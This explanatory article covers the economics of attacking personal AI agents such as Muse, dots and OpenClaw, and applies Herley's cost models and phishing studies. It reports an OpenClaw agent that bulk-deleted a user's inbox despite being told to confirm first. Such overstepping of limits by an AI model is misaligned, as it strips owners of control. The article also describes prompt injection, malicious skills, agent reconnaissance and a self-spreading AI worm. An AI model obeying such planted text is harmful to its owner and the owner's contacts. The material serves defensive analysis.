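# Attacker economics and which users of personal AI agents will be exploited first

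## What is a personal AI agent, and how can an attacker make money from one?

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files and payment methods. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns answers, an agent can send an e-mail or book and pay for a flight, and it may keep working after its owner closes the app. To do this it needs the owner's logins and often a payment card, so anyone who takes control of the agent can use them too.

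Researchers have long tried to measure how much criminals spend on and earn from spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and the trade in stolen accounts. Personal agents reached a mass public only in 2026, so any answer about which owners are worth attacking has to draw partly on research into these older crimes and partly on the first year or so of attacks on agents.

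### Two kinds of agent

Some agents run on the provider's computers. Of these, Muse has the best public figures. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched it for American adults on 8 September 2026. People write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp (SecurityWeek, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse has a dedicated computer in the cloud, which also stores the data and credentials for every service its owner connects. Meta (2026) says that a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", at first only for people who pay for ChatGPT. Their tasks include scheduling, travel, budgeting and writing code (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

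Hosted agents existed before that, but they mainly ran errands. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) are single requests, such as buying the ingredients for a breakfast, and the agent prompted the user to log in along the way. The 2026 products keep their context and continue working. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) puts dots in the same class as Muse and OpenClaw for that reason.

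OpenClaw is the main example of the other kind of agent, which runs on its owner's machine. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as free, open-source software, and it was formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to the owner's digital life: inbox, calendar, files, programs, and chat apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. Owners give it new abilities by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code, often written by strangers. ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills, held more than 3,000 by February 2026, according to Star History's *Clawflare* (2026).

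Meta's engineers decide how to isolate Muse, but OpenClaw's owners must isolate it themselves, and many don't. James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device with no isolation, and that he would not be comfortable doing so himself. A provider's protections can also fail. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 24 November that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page reach a user's private chats. A flaw in a hosted agent may expose every customer at once, but the provider can fix it for all of them with one repair, whereas a careless OpenClaw installation stays unsafe until its owner notices.

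### How many people use one, and what they connect

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse account by 21 October 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). That is roughly one adult in thirty across the two countries. Fewer use it regularly. Internal data from some weeks after the launch showed that just over 3 million people gave it at least one instruction a week (*Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, The Information). On the October call, Zuckerberg said about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, which would be some 2.5 million people (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, in Ukrainian).

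Nobody has a comparable count for OpenClaw, because no company holds its users' accounts. The usual substitute is its number of stars, which are bookmarks that visitors to the code-sharing site GitHub put on a project. Willison (2026) noted 196,000 stars in mid-February, less than three months after the first line of code was written, and Star History (2026) showed 372,800 on 19 May. Stars measure interest, and many people bookmark software they never run. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days of OpenClaw taking off, but it also reports 2 million visitors in that time, so the installation figure looks high. The audience has certainly widened. According to UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine*, running an agent required writing code until OpenClaw let people do it by typing a WhatsApp message. Version 2.0, released in September, simplified the setup further, according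 to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

Surveys give larger but less precise numbers. The consultancy EY surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority who defines its limits* (2026). It found that 16% had used an AI system that acted without human intervention in the previous six months, 10% had let an agent buy products, and 11% had let AI manage finances and carry out banking tasks. The 16% includes passengers in self-driving taxis, so it doesn't measure how many people use personal agents. Chatbot users may be the next to adopt personal agents, and 49% of American adults already used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

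For an attacker, the number of users matters less than what they have connected to their agents. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse needs connections to e-mail, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work, and Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) adds a working payment card to the list. Users seem willing to make these connections. On the October call, as Сизов recounts it, Zuckerberg named e-mail and calendars as popular connections and said that among engaged users who bought things through Muse, more than a quarter spent over $200 per purchase on average. He also passed on a remark from Plaid, which links apps to customers' bank accounts, that it had not seen such activity on any other service. Chief executives pick such figures to please investors, but these suggest that many Muse accounts are linked to a bank account.

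### Four ways in

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in something an agent reads, such as a web page, an e-mail or a document, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its owner. It works because a language model takes in its owner's orders and a stranger's e-mail as one run of text, with no boundary between them. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay on Schneier on Security by the security writer Bruce Schneier and three co-authors, traces the problem to this missing boundary. The programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent is open to theft if it can see private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. A personal agent normally does all three. The attacker doesn't have to fool the owner, or even contact them, as long as the agent reads the planted text.

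Users find and install malicious skills themselves, so an attacker can write one skill and reach more victims at little extra cost. Krebs describes an experiment in which Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), showed how easily an attacker could spread such a skill through ClawHub. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a calculator add-on that behaves normally until certain requests arrive, then acts with all the agent's privileges.

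An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, login cookies, wallet files and keys from a computer and sends them to a criminal. O'Reilly found that OpenClaw's configuration file contains every credential the agent uses, and malware that can read the owner's other files can presumably read that one too. An owner who picks up an infostealer from a pirated game, for example, may therefore lose the agent's keys, even though the attack had nothing to do with agents and required no knowledge of language models. Muse stores its credentials in Meta's cloud, where such malware can't reach them, but a stolen login cookie might still give the criminal access to the owner's session.

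The last way in requires no malware or deception. OpenClaw's owners manage it through a control panel in a web browser, and some leave that panel open to the whole internet. Anyone who finds one can read the configuration file, including its credentials, and the conversation history from every connected service. In early 2026, O'Reilly found hundreds of open panels in what he called a cursory search. That is a small fraction of any plausible estimate of OpenClaw's users, and version 2.0 has since changed the program's security. But finding open panels takes little effort, because a program can search every internet address.

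### Choosing, getting in, and getting paid

An attacker has to choose a victim, get in, and then monetise the access, meaning turn it into money they can keep. Each task takes time or money, and an attack that needs almost none of either at one stage can still fail at another. The choice of victim need not be deliberate. Amazon's security staff described a Russian-speaking intruder who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks early in 2026. Amazon judged the intruder to have little skill. When a network was well defended, the intruder moved on to a softer one, so the victims were the ones that were easy to enter.

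An attacker can take six kinds of things from a personal agent, and some are much harder to turn into cash than others. The most obvious is money, which the attacker can reach through the card on file or the bank connection. However, banks and card companies can often reverse a payment, and goods that a thief orders have to be delivered somewhere. Cryptocurrency avoids both problems, because no bank can reverse a transfer and nothing has to be delivered. Schneier and his co-authors mention agents that attackers have already manipulated into sending coins to the wrong wallet.

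Paid AI access is a newer thing to steal. An agent on the owner's machine usually uses a commercial model and stores the key that the model's provider uses to bill the owner. A thief with that key can use the model at the owner's expense or resell the access. Dehghantanha lists running up a victim's bills as an attack goal in its own right.

An attacker may be able to make money from private data by blackmailing the owner or selling it to other criminals. An agent can expose an unusual amount of data. O'Reilly wrote that an intruder could use an open panel to get everything the agent had seen, including months of private messages and file attachments.

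Some of that material will belong to an employer. Krebs notes that agents are popular with developers and IT workers, who hold keys to company systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a trial of dots by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton's agent answered a bookkeeper's questions, drafted an e-mail to a lawyer about company policy, and found the lease and budget documents to fill in an insurance form. An intruder in that agent would have had free access to a small firm's paperwork. Researchers at Orca Security warn that in larger firms, intruders who have already got in could manipulate agents with trusted access to reach better-guarded systems.

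An attacker can also exploit the trust of the owner's contacts, who take less effort to exploit than strangers. Through the open panels O'Reilly found, an attacker could write to those contacts as the owner and insert messages into existing conversations. "Here Comes the AI Worm", which the Schneier essay describes, automated this in an experiment. A planted e-mail made an assistant copy the hostile text, along with private data, into the next e-mails it drafted, and those e-mails infected the recipients' assistants.

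### How an agent differs from an e-mail account

Criminals already value e-mail accounts because anyone who can read a person's mail can reset that person's passwords on other sites. An attacker who takes control of an agent with access to the inbox can do the same.

One advantage of hijacking an agent rather than a mailbox is that the owner's other accounts are already open. A thief in a mailbox has to reset the passwords for the bank, the shop and the cloud storage one at a time. Each reset sends a notice that the owner may see, and many services also require a second proof of identity, such as a code on the owner's phone. An agent already holds working keys to many services because its owner logged it in. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former security chief, told early adopters in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that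 makes agents useful also endangers their users.

Another is that owners don't expect to watch their agents. Muse keeps working after the app is closed, and the owner of any agent gets used to finding e-mails sent and errands done. Theft can pass for normal activity because it runs through the agent's everyday connections. O'Reilly adds that an intruder in the control panel can filter out messages and alter replies before the owner sees them. Even an owner who is watching may be too slow. In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's inbox in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. That was a malfunction, but a hijacked agent would work at the same speed.

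The third difference bears most directly on who gets attacked. A thief who steals a mailbox has to search the messages for signs of money, but an attacker who controls an agent can ask it what it has access to. Schneier and his co-authors describe a stage of "reconnaissance" in which the planted instructions make the model reveal which services it is connected to and what it can do there. They observe that this stage usually comes before the break-in in ordinary computer crime, but after it with agents. An attacker could break into agents indiscriminately, have each one report what it can reach, and only then choose which owners deserve more effort. The two research attacks that the essay follows from start to finish both skipped this stage, so it remains theoretical in those cases. If it works in practice, the attacker needs to know nothing about an owner beforehand, and an owner whose agent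 reports a bank connection and a crypto wallet is a more valuable target than one whose agent reports a calendar and a shopping list.

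## When is it worth attacking one particular user?

Before breaking in, an attacker usually can't tell whether an agent's owner has anything worth stealing, such as a crypto wallet, but must still decide whether that person is worth the time and money. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied this kind of decision in several papers from 2010 onwards, which dealt with spam, password theft and e-mail scams. His calculations use only the cost of an attack, its success rate and the money it brings in, so they apply to agents with little change.

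### Why most people escape

Herley observed that most people neglect security, yet few seem to suffer for it. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013), Dinei Florêncio and Herley cited a survey by the security company Webroot in which 90% of respondents reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year. If a person's security were only as good as its weakest point, as engineers often assume, far more people would have lost their accounts.

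Part of the answer is that there are too few criminals to target everyone individually. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, Herley imagines two million attackers facing two billion internet users. Even with that many attackers, about one for every three software developers in the world, each would have a thousand people to deal with. Most people's weakest point goes unnoticed because nobody has time to look for it.

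The 5% estimate is old, and more recent numbers are higher. Voce and Morgan (2026) surveyed 10,593 internet users for *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*. In the previous year, 20.6% had suffered identity crime or misuse, mostly someone getting into a financial account, and 11.4% had fallen for fraud or a scam. A further result was that 21.5% reported malware, though many of them only suspected it. Respondents' use of several safety measures also fell for the second year running.

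The typical victim lost little, however. Among small-business owners and other working people, the median loss from identity crime or fraud ranged from nothing to 209 Australian dollars. Those figures exclude refunded money, so thieves may sometimes have kept more. Criminals evidently reach many more people than Florêncio and Herley's estimate implies, and much of the remaining question is why they get so little from most of them.

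### What an attack has to earn

An attack is worth repeating only if it makes money on average. Herley writes this condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attempt and C is the average cost. The average covers every attempt, including the failures. The cost covers finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in. Many people treat the cost of online crime as zero, but Herley argues that this can't be right. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would swamp all other traffic.

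Florêncio and Herley spell the condition out for an attack on a whole population:

profit = (1 − F) × (sum over everyone attacked of p × G) − C(N)

Here p is the chance that a given person falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would get from that person, and C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. F is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud after the victim has fallen for it.

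Suppose a criminal guesses that people use their dog's name as a banking password. Suppose also that 1% of people do so, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. If each account holds $100, the attacker earns an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. Other criminals will have the same idea and get into the same accounts. If a hundred of them share the money, each earns a millionth of a dollar per person. According to the paper *Small World*, such collisions always reduce the total that attackers can take, and the problem worsens as victims become rarer.

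The same arithmetic applies to criminals who use one account to reach another. Someone who steals 1,000 Facebook passwords might find that 1% of the owners use the same password at their bank, and that a program can work out the bank username for 1% of those. On those assumptions, the thief has about a one in ten chance of getting into even one bank account.

Personal agents change this part of the calculation the most, because their owners have already connected the accounts. If, say, a quarter of hijacked agents had a payment card or bank connection, 1,000 of them would offer 250 routes to money, compared with the 0.1 that the Facebook thief could expect.

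An attacker who can make an agent move money may not be able to collect it. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which AI agents trade shares. An attacker can produce a false news item for less than a cent, and each agent fooled by it places a trade of about $16,000, none of which goes to the attacker. Someone who traded ahead of the agents could make roughly $10 from each, but would need capital and access to a broker, which the paper's hypothetical attacker doesn't have.

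### Mass attacks and tailored attacks

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows. In a mass attack, which he calls "scalable", doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

The cost of a tailored attack is proportional to the number of people attacked, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. An attack is tailored if it requires work on each victim, such as researching where someone went to school to answer a security question, or writing a phishing message based on what the attacker knows about them. Spam, ordinary phishing and self-spreading viruses are mass attacks.

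A criminal running a mass attack has no reason to choose between people. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports a talk in which Herley said that in this case "you attack everyone as often as possible." But because millions of people see the attack, defenders notice it and rival criminals copy it, so the return on each attempt falls. Few kinds of attack can scale this way, since any manual step rules it out.

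Some crimes are easy to scale at one stage and hard to scale at another. Criminals can steal bank passwords by the million, but they often need "money mules", people who receive a transfer that the bank could reverse and send it on in a form it can't. Each mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so Herley identifies recruiting mules as the limit on the whole business. Attacks on agents look similar. Planting hostile text or a malicious skill is a mass attack, but blackmailing an owner, or impersonating one convincingly to a friend, has traditionally required a person's time for each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) considers the possibility that a language model could do that work cheaply.

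### Value that is concentrated and visible

Herley, in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), asks what a tailored attacker needs in order to do as well as a mass attacker who spends the same amount. The revenue of either is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share of attempts that succeed) and V is the average value taken from each victim. Using the subscript t for tailored and m for mass, the tailored attacker needs

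Y<sub>t</sub> / Y<sub>m</sub> ≥ (N<sub>m</sub> / N<sub>t</sub>) × (V<sub>m</sub> / V<sub>t</sub>)

The tailored attacker must therefore make up for reaching fewer people by succeeding more often, taking more from each victim, or both. Herley considers a spam campaign that sent 350 million e-mails and brought in about $2,800, and assumes that it cost the same amount. An attacker who spent an hour on each target at the American minimum wage could attack 386 people for that money. To match the spammer, this attacker's success rate multiplied by the average amount taken from each victim would have to be about 900,000 times higher.

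A better yield can't close a gap of that size. In one experiment that Herley cites, personal details made phishing messages only 4.5 times as successful. Competition also hurts the tailored attacker, because mass attackers flood the market with whatever they steal and drive down its price, while the tailored attacker's hourly cost stays the same. Herley compares this to a corner shop competing with a supermarket chain on price. Like the shop, the tailored attacker has to sell something the larger competitor doesn't.

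A tailored attacker has to go after people who are worth far more than average. If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people but the tailored attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, a yield ten times higher is enough to match the mass attacker's return. This works only if value is concentrated, meaning that a few people have much more to steal than everyone else, and visible, so that the attacker can tell who those people are. Wealth and fame are both highly concentrated.

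Visibility is harder, since the attacker needs to see what they could take. As Herley points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them is not a reliable way to get rich. A billionaire's fortune is mostly in forms that nobody can transfer from a laptop. A software developer with a modest salary and a crypto wallet that an agent can open might be a better target, but outsiders can't see the wallet.

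### Finding the few who are worth attacking

Herley calls a person viable for a given attack if they would fall for it and would also bring in more than it costs. The density, d, is the share of the population who are viable. An attacker can't see viability directly and has to rely on clues such as a person's job, their address or the software they use. Suppose that a share *a* of viable people show some clue, and a smaller share *b* of everyone else do. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person who shows the clue is viable:

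P(viable | clue) = d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × b)

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after seeing the clue = (a / b) × d / (1 − d)

The clue multiplies the starting odds by a/b, which is how many times commoner it is among viable people than among the rest.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker can't make a profit unless at least one attempt in 20 succeeds. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999 and the attacker needs odds of 1 to 19, so the clue must be 9,999 / 19, or about 526, times more common among viable people than among others. Herley gets 500 by dividing the required success rate by the density of viable people, an approximation for rare targets. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. If the clue picked out 50 of them, it could pick out at most 950 of the other 999,900,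 or fewer than one in a thousand.

Few tests are that good, even in medicine, where doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from. Herley notes that mammograms give a positive result about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it, and that the equivalent figure for diagnosing appendicitis is about 7.8.

Herley's article gets one number wrong, though the mistake doesn't overturn the argument. Herley writes that clues which give a 90% chance of finding a viable target when one person in 100 is viable give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. The correct figure is about 0.88%, or one in 113. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. When one person in 100 is viable, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the clues must be 9 × 99 = 891 times as common among viable people as among others. When one in 100,000 is viable, the starting odds are 1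 to 99,999, and multiplying them by 891 gives odds of about 1 to 112.

The error comes from treating the chance of success as proportional to density, which turns a thousandfold fall in density into a thousandfold fall from 90%. That approximation works only while the chance is small. At a density of one in 100, it would give a chance of 891%. The attacker's chance is therefore ten times higher than the article's figure, but it still falls from nearly certain to very unlikely.

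An attacker who can't find good enough clues has to ignore most of the people who would have paid. The Nigerian-scam paper calculates this for an attacker who, given one viable person and one who isn't, ranks them correctly 95% of the time. A success earns 20 times what a failure costs. The table shows the shares of viable people this attacker should attack to make the most money, and the resulting number of victims per million people.

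| Viable people per million | Share of them attacked | Victims per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.3% | 6,830 |
| 1,000 | 30.1% | 301 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.06 |

The number of viable people falls by a factor of 1,000 from the top row to the bottom, and the number of victims falls by a factor of more than 100,000, even though the attacker's skill, costs and winnings are the same in every row. In the last row, ten people in a million would be profitable to attack, but almost all of them are safe because the attacker can't identify them.

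Practice would give attackers better clues about who is a viable target, but Herley sees a Catch-22. Attackers learn what viable targets look like by finding many of them, and where such targets are rare, only someone who already knows what to look for can afford the search. An attacker may also run out of money before the first success. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a criminal with $10,000 can pay for 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance that all of them fail, however large the prize.

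An attacker can instead attack everyone, which is profitable if d, the fraction of people who are viable, is greater than C / (G + C). G is now the net gain from a viable person, and C is the cost of an attempt. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from each success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. When an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, a net gain of less than a dollar is enough.

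Attackers also target fewer people when victims are vulnerable to different attacks. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker goes after 34% of the viable targets when a single attack works on all of them, but only 2% when they fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack. This is why someone with a weak password can go unharmed if other people's passwords are weak in different ways.

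Agents probably reduce that protection, because millions of people use the same few products. Text that hijacks one person's Muse has a fair chance of working on another's, while a detail like the name of someone's dog helps only in attacking that person.

### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

A scammer can also find viable people by getting them to identify themselves. In the scam that gives Herley's paper its title, a stranger writes to offer a share of a fortune stuck abroad, then asks for a series of fees to release it. In one online collection of these e-mails, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country, even though the story is so well known that mentioning Nigeria looks like a mistake.

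Herley's explanation for absurd scam e-mails is that they cost almost nothing to send, but each reply begins a long correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Most people who answered a plausible e-mail would become suspicious before they sent any money. An absurd one puts those people off at the start, and the few who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

A scammer can earn more from a less believable letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each correspondence that comes to nothing wastes $20 of the scammer's time, and each victim who pays brings in $1,500 after costs. A plausible letter draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay. The scammer makes $15,000 from those ten and loses $19,800 on the other 990, for a net loss of $4,800. An absurd letter draws only 50 replies, five of them from people who will pay. The scammer makes $7,500 from those five and loses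 $900 on the other 45, for a profit of $6,600.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley has no data on which letters succeed, and it offers other explanations. Scammers may simply copy friends and relatives who made money with the same letter. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, and a Nigerian gang can more easily stage a meeting with a fake official in Nigeria than in Romania. Most of the letters might come from beginners who earn nothing. Herley has shown that an absurd letter could be more profitable, but not that scammers chose it for that reason.

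Attackers can use a low-effort first stage to choose targets for a more laborious second one, whether or not Nigerian scammers intended their e-mails to work that way. A hijacked agent that reports what it is connected to could sort people better than any scam e-mail, because answering an absurd e-mail suggests that a person is gullible but doesn't show how much they have saved.

### A worked example

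The figures in this example are illustrative. They are round numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody measured them.

Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 to plant hostile text where 1,000,000 agents will read it, or half a cent per agent. If the text hijacks 0.01% of them, the attacker controls 100 agents. At an average of $200 each, after the costs of turning access into cash, they bring in $20,000, or two cents per agent reached, for a profit of $15,000. The profit would disappear if the text hijacked only 0.0025% of the agents, or if the attacker could keep only $50 from each victim. A bank can therefore make the attack unprofitable by blocking more payments, even if it prevents no hijackings.

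A tailored attacker spends $150 of labour on each target, perhaps to study the person and write messages that their agent will take seriously. One attempt in 20 succeeds, so each success costs $3,000 in labour. To break even, the attacker must be able to take and keep an average of $3,000 from each victim, 15 times what the mass attacker gets. With the same $5,000, the tailored attacker could approach 33 people and expect one or two successes. Each victim would have to bring in about $12,000 to match the mass attacker's $15,000 profit.

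Many people have $12,000, so the difficulty is knowing who they are. Suppose that one agent owner in 100 has $30,000 in cryptocurrency that an intruder could move, and the rest have nothing worth taking. An attacker who picked owners at random would spend $150 on each and get back $15 on average. The attacker would break even if one in ten of the chosen owners had the money. By Bayes' rule, that requires a clue 11 times as common among owners who have the money as among those who don't. Membership of a forum for crypto traders might be enough. If only one owner in 10,000 had the money, the clue would have to be 1,111 times as common, and it's hard to think of one that good other than a public boast.

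The mass attacker can avoid the problem by hijacking agents first and choosing which owners to target afterwards. On average, one of the 100 agents already under the attacker's control belongs to someone with $30,000 in cryptocurrency, and the attacker may learn this from the agent. If $150 of extra work on that owner succeeds half the time, it adds an average of almost $15,000 and nearly doubles the profit.

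### How well does the model match real victims?

Some Australian fraud data fit the behaviour of profit-seeking criminals well. Voce and Morgan found that the most common frauds involved buying and selling online, typically in many transactions for small sums, as one would expect from mass attackers. Profit-seeking criminals would also switch targets when one became harder to attack, and they may have done so. The share of people who had a financial account compromised fell from 17.7% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025, while the share who suffered other kinds of identity compromise rose from 4.8% to 5.7%. Voce and Morgan suggest that banks had tightened their checks and that criminals may have moved on to accounts with phone companies, utilities and government services.

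People with higher incomes and owners of small businesses were also more likely to be victims, which fits the idea that attackers target people with more money. But so were younger people, people with a restrictive health condition, and people who mainly speak a language other than English, though these groups aren't obviously richer than others. Some of them may be easier to deceive or spend more time in places where scammers operate, which would raise attackers' success rate rather than the value of each success. The survey can't separate those explanations from deliberate targeting.

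Tailored attacks do fall on a small minority, as Herley predicted, but not always on the wealthy. Virus Bulletin's *Research paper profiles victims of targeted attacks* (2015) reported that large organisations working in national security and international affairs were at highest risk. Attackers, often spies, target these organisations for their information.

Florêncio and Herley deliberately leave out spies and anyone who acts from revenge, jealousy, curiosity or a wish for fame. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes a criminal who spreads attacks over many soft targets from a state that hardly cares what an attack costs and from someone who just wants to cause disruption. The paper is about the software that many financial agents share, but the distinction applies to personal agents as well. A journalist or dissident whose government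 wants to read their messages may be attacked even if the attack would make no profit.

It also doesn't help someone whose attacker is a former partner. In the Australian survey, current or former partners and family members were responsible for 15% of incidents of online abuse and harassment, and for 32.6% of the stalking and harassment. A former partner has no trouble finding a viable target and may already know personal details such as the dog's name. They want to read the owner's messages or follow the owner's movements, and an agent connected to e-mail, calendar and smart-home devices would let them do both.

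The model also leaves out the victim's losses. Herley discusses a case in which intruders spent several hours getting into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices. Honan said they could have gone on to his bank accounts. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, because the intruders would have struggled to make any money from what they had. Even if Herley is right, Honan still lost his files. A profit model would rate an attack like this as hardly worth attempting, even though it may do the victim serious harm.

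Criminals can also profit from a victim's loss by demanding a ransom. Voce and Morgan found that the share of people hit by ransomware that locks or disrupts a device rose from 2.5% to 3.1% between 2024 and 2025. Herley notes that ransom works best on people who don't keep backups. An agent's owner with an empty bank account has nothing a thief could sell, but might pay a good deal to recover ten years of family photographs.

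## How much do mass phishing and tailored phishing earn?

The worked example in the last section used invented figures, but researchers have measured some of the real ones, mostly for e-mail. A phishing e-mail earns money only if a mail server accepts it, the spam filter leaves it in the inbox, the recipient opens it, clicks the link and types in a password, and the criminal then uses that password to take money that the bank doesn't recover. Each study covers only some of these steps, for one kind of message in one period, so multiplying rates from different studies would give a figure that doesn't describe any real attack.

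### One sale in 12 million messages

The most detailed count of the early steps is from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), which studied how often spam leads to a sale. Instead of sending spam themselves, the researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent orders through a layer of intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the orders passing through them, so that the links led to copies of the criminals' websites that took no card numbers and installed no malware. People received the same spam as they would have otherwise.

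The study covered about 470 million e-mails over five and a half weeks. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, "Postcard" and "April Fool", tried to get people to install malware disguised as software for viewing an electronic greeting card.

| Step | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing list | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Messages a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
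| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the file | 28 | 316 | 225 |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages, and spam filters then removed most of those. The researchers couldn't count how many reached an inbox, but they had added their own test accounts to the mailing lists. In those accounts, Gmail let through about one pharmacy message in 15,000, Yahoo one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. Yet about one address in 33,000 produced a visit to the pharmacy. If every provider had filtered as strictly as Gmail, nearly half of the people who saw the message would have had to click on it to produce that many visits, so most of the clicks probably came from people with weaker filters. Response rates were lowest in the United States and highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria. The researchers attributed such differences mainly to filtering and user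 education, not to interest in the products.

Visitors were about 30 times as likely to run a free program as to try to buy something. About one in 12 visitors to the greeting-card sites ran the file, but only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything.

The 28 purchases would have come to $2,731.88, or a little under $8 for every million messages. The researchers assumed that a spammer advertising someone else's pharmacy would keep about half of that. At the time, hiring a service to send spam cost roughly $80 per million messages, about 20 times what such a spammer could afford. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since they already controlled the network that sent the spam.

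The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity. On that basis, the pharmacy spam would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, a good income for a small group but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM expert had claimed for Storm. The estimate is rough, because 28 sales could easily have been 20 or 40 by chance. The researchers also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

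### From a click to a fraud

A phishing page has to get a password from the visitor, and someone then has to use it. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies these steps using a year of records from a large, unnamed financial company, from October 2018 to September 2019. Many phishing pages load logos and other files from the website they imitate, and some send the victim on to the real site afterwards, so the imitated company can see some of the visits in its own records. The method covered about 39% of the known web hosts with phishing pages aimed at the company. When a visitor's browser carried an identifier from an earlier visit to the real site, the company could match the visit to a customer's account and check what happened to the account.

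Of the customers identified this way, 7.42% later had a fraudulent transaction on their account, on average about five days after the visit. Oest and colleagues call this a lower bound because they couldn't follow the other visitors. The number of victims is therefore an undercount, but the fraud rate among the other visitors could be higher or lower. The company was also securing affected accounts during the study, which probably prevented some fraud. However, some customers may have lost their passwords in another way. The criminals also didn't necessarily keep money from all of the 7.42%, because a company can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction.

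Most phishing attacks are short and reach few people. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing services took almost nine hours on average to detect an attack, and by then 63% of the victims had visited. Browser warnings more than halved the attacks' effectiveness within two hours of detection. But the largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the visitors, averaging about 74 times as many visitors per attack as the rest. One campaign ran for 259 days. Most phishers apparently do much worse than the average suggests, as expected from Herley's account of competition among mass attackers.

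The total of 4.8 million victims in the paper's abstract is a count of recorded events. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was much smaller.

A stolen password doesn't always open the account. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this at Google using stolen passwords. They gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from breaches of other companies. They also found 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits, which are ready-made fake login pages, and 788,000 potential victims of keyloggers, malware that records what people type and often also copies saved passwords.

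| Source of the password | Matched the victim's current Google password | Chance of a hijacked account, compared with a random user |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of another company | 7% | about 10 times |
| Keylogger | 12% | about 40 times |
| Phishing | 25% | about 400 times |

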